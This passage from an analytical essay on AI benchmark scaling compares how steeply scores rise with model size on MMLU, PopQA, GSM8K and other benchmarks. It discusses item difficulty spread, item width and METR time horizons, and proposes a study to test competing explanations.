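In the paper's results, Harmony falls as models get larger in the Qwen and Llama families but rises in the Gemma and OLMo families. If the parts of a benchmark differed only in difficulty, every family should improve on them in roughly the same order. The opposite trends suggest that families improve on different parts, although the division into parts also differs from model to model.

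### Narrow and broad benchmarks on the same models

A cleaner comparison uses the same models on several benchmarks. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* gives scores for six Qwen3 models and six Qwen2.5 models. The table shows how much larger a model must be for its score to go from 10% to 90%, calculated from the smallest and largest model in each family. TriviaQA and PopQA consist of short factual questions, and many of PopQA's are about little-known people and things. MATH consists of competition problems at five levels of difficulty.

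| Benchmark | Score, Qwen3 0.6B to 32B | Rise, Qwen3 | Rise, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 41% to 85% | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| TriviaQA | 19% to 77% | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| GSM8K | 68% to 96% | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| MATH | 56% to 88% | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| PopQA | 13% to 28% | 7.8 | 8.9 |

*10–90 rise in orders of magnitude of model size. The MMLU figures include a correction for guessing.*

MMLU covers the most subjects and has one of the steepest curves in both families. GSM8K covers only school arithmetic, yet its curve is about as steep. MATH also covers a single subject, but its curve is shallower than MMLU's, perhaps because it deliberately mixes easy and hard problems. If covering fewer subjects made curves steeper, MMLU should have the shallowest curve of the three.

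GSM8K's place in the table is uncertain because its scores are so high. If errors in the answer key cap the score at 98%, its rise in the Qwen3 family shortens from 3.1 orders of magnitude to 2.5. A cap of 95% on MMLU would shorten MMLU's rise to 2.5 as well, so either benchmark could be slightly steeper. A strong effect of breadth would make MMLU's curve much shallower than GSM8K's, and these scores don't fit that pattern.

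The table also omits GPQA, because several of the small models score within a few points of guessing. Model size is only a rough substitute for compute or capability, since developers don't always train small and large models in the same way.

### What single questions add

PopQA and TriviaQA use the same format, but PopQA's rise is two and a half times as long. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* offers an explanation based on single questions. The study asked each model every question 20 times and fitted a curve that could not fall as models got stronger. It measured a question's width as the share of the model range over which the middle half of the improvement took place.

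Among questions on which models improved, the improvement was about equally concentrated on PopQA and TriviaQA. But 62% of PopQA's questions had a completely flat curve in the Qwen3 family. Most of these must be questions that every model failed, since the best model scored only 28% overall. If we assume that models always failed the flat questions and leave them out, scores on the rest go from 34% to 74%, and the rise shortens from 7.8 orders of magnitude to 4.4. Much of the shallowness of PopQA's curve therefore comes from questions that all six models failed, and how sharply scores rose on the others hardly matters.

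Those questions could be very hard, which would make this a case of wide difficulty spread, or they could be faulty or depend on facts missing from the training data. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) finds a similar group of questions for models that process images and text. It tracks individual questions as compute increases and labels some "ceiling-bound". At the highest levels of compute, accuracy was still below 20% in 85% of these cases. The probability of the correct answer had risen by more than 5 points in 32% of them and fallen by more than 5 points in 28%. A benchmark with many such questions will stall well below 100% and need a ceiling correction.

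GPQA has the widest questions of the six benchmarks in all three groups of models that *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* examined. It also has the largest share of questions on which stronger models did significantly worse than weaker ones, at 48–58% depending on the group, compared with 4–8% for MATH. About half of GPQA's questions therefore have no clear place on a single scale of difficulty. Some of these reversals come from faults in the questions, such as duplicate answer options.

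These widths can't be converted into ECI points or compute. The six models are spaced equally, so the step from 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters counts as much as the step from 14 to 32 billion. The results show which benchmarks have wider questions on these models, but not how much steeper a benchmark would be if its questions were sharper.

### BoolQ and HellaSwag

BoolQ and HellaSwag seem to be the clearest exceptions to the idea that scores rise more steeply when questions vary less in difficulty. *Item Response Scaling Laws* analysed 6,612 checkpoints (saved stages of training) of models with between 4 million and 1 billion parameters. The standard deviation of item difficulty was 0.19 on BoolQ and 0.29 on HellaSwag, compared with 0.55 on ARC Challenge. When the results were arranged from weak to strong models and from easy to hard questions, ARC Challenge showed a clear gradient, but BoolQ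 and HellaSwag showed almost none.

Scores on a test with a narrow spread of difficulty can still rise slowly with ability if the questions discriminate poorly, meaning that stronger models do only slightly better on them. If a test has 100 identical questions, its difficulty spread is zero. For models whose abilities range from −2 to +2, the score goes from 0.2% for the weakest to 99.8% for the strongest if each question has a slope of 3, but only from 35% to 65% if each has a slope of 0.3.

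In the formula that combines spread and width, a slope of 0.3 corresponds to an item width of about 5.7. Including a difficulty spread of 0.19 changes the total by less than 0.1%.

*Item Response Scaling Laws* attributes these two benchmarks' low precision to how uniform their questions are. But uniform questions with steep slopes would measure very precisely the models whose ability is close to the questions' difficulty. So either the slopes must be low, or the questions must be too easy or too hard for the models. The paper reports how much the slopes vary, but not their average.

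Another possible explanation is that the models were small. When models are close to guessing, they do about equally badly on every question, so the questions look equally difficult even if larger models would do much better on some than on others. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in models with up to 17 billion parameters trained under controlled conditions, accuracy gains on HellaSwag accelerate at low levels of compute and slow at higher ones, the usual S shape. HellaSwag may therefore look flat partly because small models show only the early part of this curve.

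The two benchmarks still show that difficulty spread alone doesn't determine steepness. They are weaker evidence that very uniform benchmarks have shallow score curves, because nobody has measured their spread and item width using models that cover the full range from low to high scores.

### In what sense a benchmark is homogeneous

Questions can be similar in subject, in wording, in how long they take people, or in how hard models find them. The difficulty spread is the variation in how hard models find the questions, and METR's measurements show how much it can differ from the variation in how long they take people.

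On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and only 27 minutes at 80%. METR's logistic curve gives a model's success rate as

success = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

where t is the time a task takes a skilled person and h is the model's 50% horizon. The first horizon is 10.7 times the second, or 3.42 doublings. A success rate of 80% corresponds to log-odds of 1.39, so β is 1.39/3.42, or about 0.41 per doubling. The 10–90 rise is 4.39/0.41, or about 11 doublings.

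On a hypothetical benchmark whose tasks all take people 4 hours 49 minutes, a model with a horizon of 7 minutes should complete 10% of the tasks, and a model would need a horizon of about 200 hours to complete 90%. If the horizon doubles every four months, going from 10% to 90% would take 3.6 years. That is as slow as on Humanity's Last Exam, even though all the tasks take people the same time. At roughly 5 ECI points per doubling, the rise is about 54 points, almost the same as on WeirdML.

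This calculation assumes that β is the same for all models. METR's figures describe one model on tasks of different lengths, whereas the imagined benchmark tests different models on tasks of one length. If newer models' success rates fell more steeply as tasks got longer, scores would rise faster. The result also depends on the 80% horizon. If it had been one hour instead of 27 minutes, the rise would take about 7 doublings, or 2.4 years.

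Even so, human time evidently accounts for only part of a task's difficulty for an AI model. The total width implied by β is 4.2 doublings. If single tasks had a width of 5 ECI points, or one doubling, the difficulties of tasks that take people the same time would have a standard deviation of about 4.1 doublings, a factor of 17. A one-hour task could then easily be as hard for a model as a typical 4-minute or 17-hour task. The spread would be smaller if single tasks were wider.

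Other human judgements of difficulty predict model performance better in simple settings. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) tested models on nine sets of questions, each designed to get harder as it went on. Performance fell in the intended order in eight of the sets. The exception was vocabulary, where the later questions were no harder for the models than the earlier ones.

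*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single scale with 18. Each scale has a written rubric for rating what an item demands, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. Eleven of the scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover complications such as the volume of a task. A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks.

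The ratings distinguish benchmarks whose items require the same level of the intended skill from those whose items are similar in their other demands. For example, every item in a logical reasoning benchmark might have a demand of 3 on the logical reasoning scale, while the specialist knowledge required ranges from none to a great deal. Zhou and colleagues find that many benchmarks either lack items at certain levels of the skill they claim to measure or also require other skills.

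Requiring an extra skill can widen the range of capability over which models begin to solve a question. Suppose a reasoning question also requires some chemistry. Two models with the same general capability may differ in chemistry, so one solves the question and the other doesn't. Across many models, the change from failure to success is then gradual, even if the question has a sharp threshold for each model family. Scores on a benchmark with a narrow-sounding title can therefore rise slowly as capability increases, because its questions draw on several skills.

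### A decisive test

The explanations could be tested against each other by measuring item difficulty and width on one set of models, predicting each benchmark's rise, and checking the predictions on later models. No published study has done all of this, but *Item Response Scaling Laws* comes close to the first half. It writes a benchmark's score as the average of its item curves:

score = (1/N) Σ σ(dⱼ(θ − zⱼ))

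where θ is a model's ability, and zⱼ and dⱼ are the difficulty and slope of item j. The researchers split benchmarks into easier and harder halves, estimated each model's ability from the easier half alone, and used it to predict the curve for the harder half. They also predicted scores on ARC Challenge from abilities measured on ARC Easy. The predictions followed the real curves closely. But the models that supplied the item difficulties were of the same sizes as the models in the test, so the predictions didn't extend to more capable ones.

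A full test would start with a few dozen benchmarks on which current models score between 20% and 60%. Each model would attempt every item several times with the same harness and compute limit. For each benchmark, researchers would estimate the capability axis using only the other benchmarks. They would then fit a difficulty and a slope for every item, average the fitted curves within each benchmark, and publish the predicted 10–90 rise before testing any later model.

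Some of the data already exist, because *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* released item difficulties for 25 benchmarks. For most of these, it used 12 models of 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters, with up to 32 attempts per item. However, the paper's main statistical model gives every item the same slope, so it can't detect differences in item width. The paper also rescales each benchmark's difficulties to run from 0 to 1 before comparing them, which removes the differences in spread needed for the test.

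Item width is hard to measure for very easy and very hard items. *GIM* (2026), which analyses 820 items that combine several cognitive skills, finds the steepest slopes among items of medium difficulty and low slopes among the easiest and hardest. This is partly because results hardly vary when nearly every model fails an item, so they can't reveal a steep slope. Treating those low slopes as accurate would make hard items look wide and the predicted curve too shallow.

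Items that no current model solves are an even bigger problem, because their difficulty could be anywhere above the tested range. This would make PopQA scores nearly impossible to predict. One solution is to publish a range of predictions, from one that assumes all unsolved items are only slightly harder than those models solve now to one that assumes none will ever be solved. Another is to estimate their difficulty from ratings like those of Zhou and colleagues, which don't require any model to have solved the item.

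Testing models repeatedly on each item would also show whether scores rise because models solve items that earlier models never solved or because they solve items more reliably. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) finds that newer generations of models gain mainly in these two ways. If a benchmark's items vary widely in difficulty and success on each one rises quickly as models improve, most of the gain should come from newly solved items. If the items are similar in difficulty and success on each one rises gradually, most of the gain should come from greater reliability on items that models already solve sometimes.

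The possible results point to different explanations:

| Result on later models | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|
| Predictions hold, and benchmarks differ mainly in difficulty spread | Spread of difficulty |
| Predictions hold, and benchmarks differ mainly in item width | Single questions and scoring rules |
| Rises are shorter than predicted on all benchmarks of one skill | Faster progress on that skill |
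| The order of benchmarks changes with the capability scale, the floor or the ceiling | Artefacts of measurement |

Researchers could use the same data to test whether narrow subject matter has an effect of its own. They would account for the predicted rise, then compare what remains on single-subject and many-subject benchmarks. Suppose they have 12 narrow and 13 broad benchmarks, and the remaining error in each rise is about 25%. The difference between the two groups would then have a standard error of about 10%, so the test could detect an effect of roughly 20% or more. The measured rises differ by a factor of three, so a smaller effect could not be the main reason some benchmarks climb faster than others.
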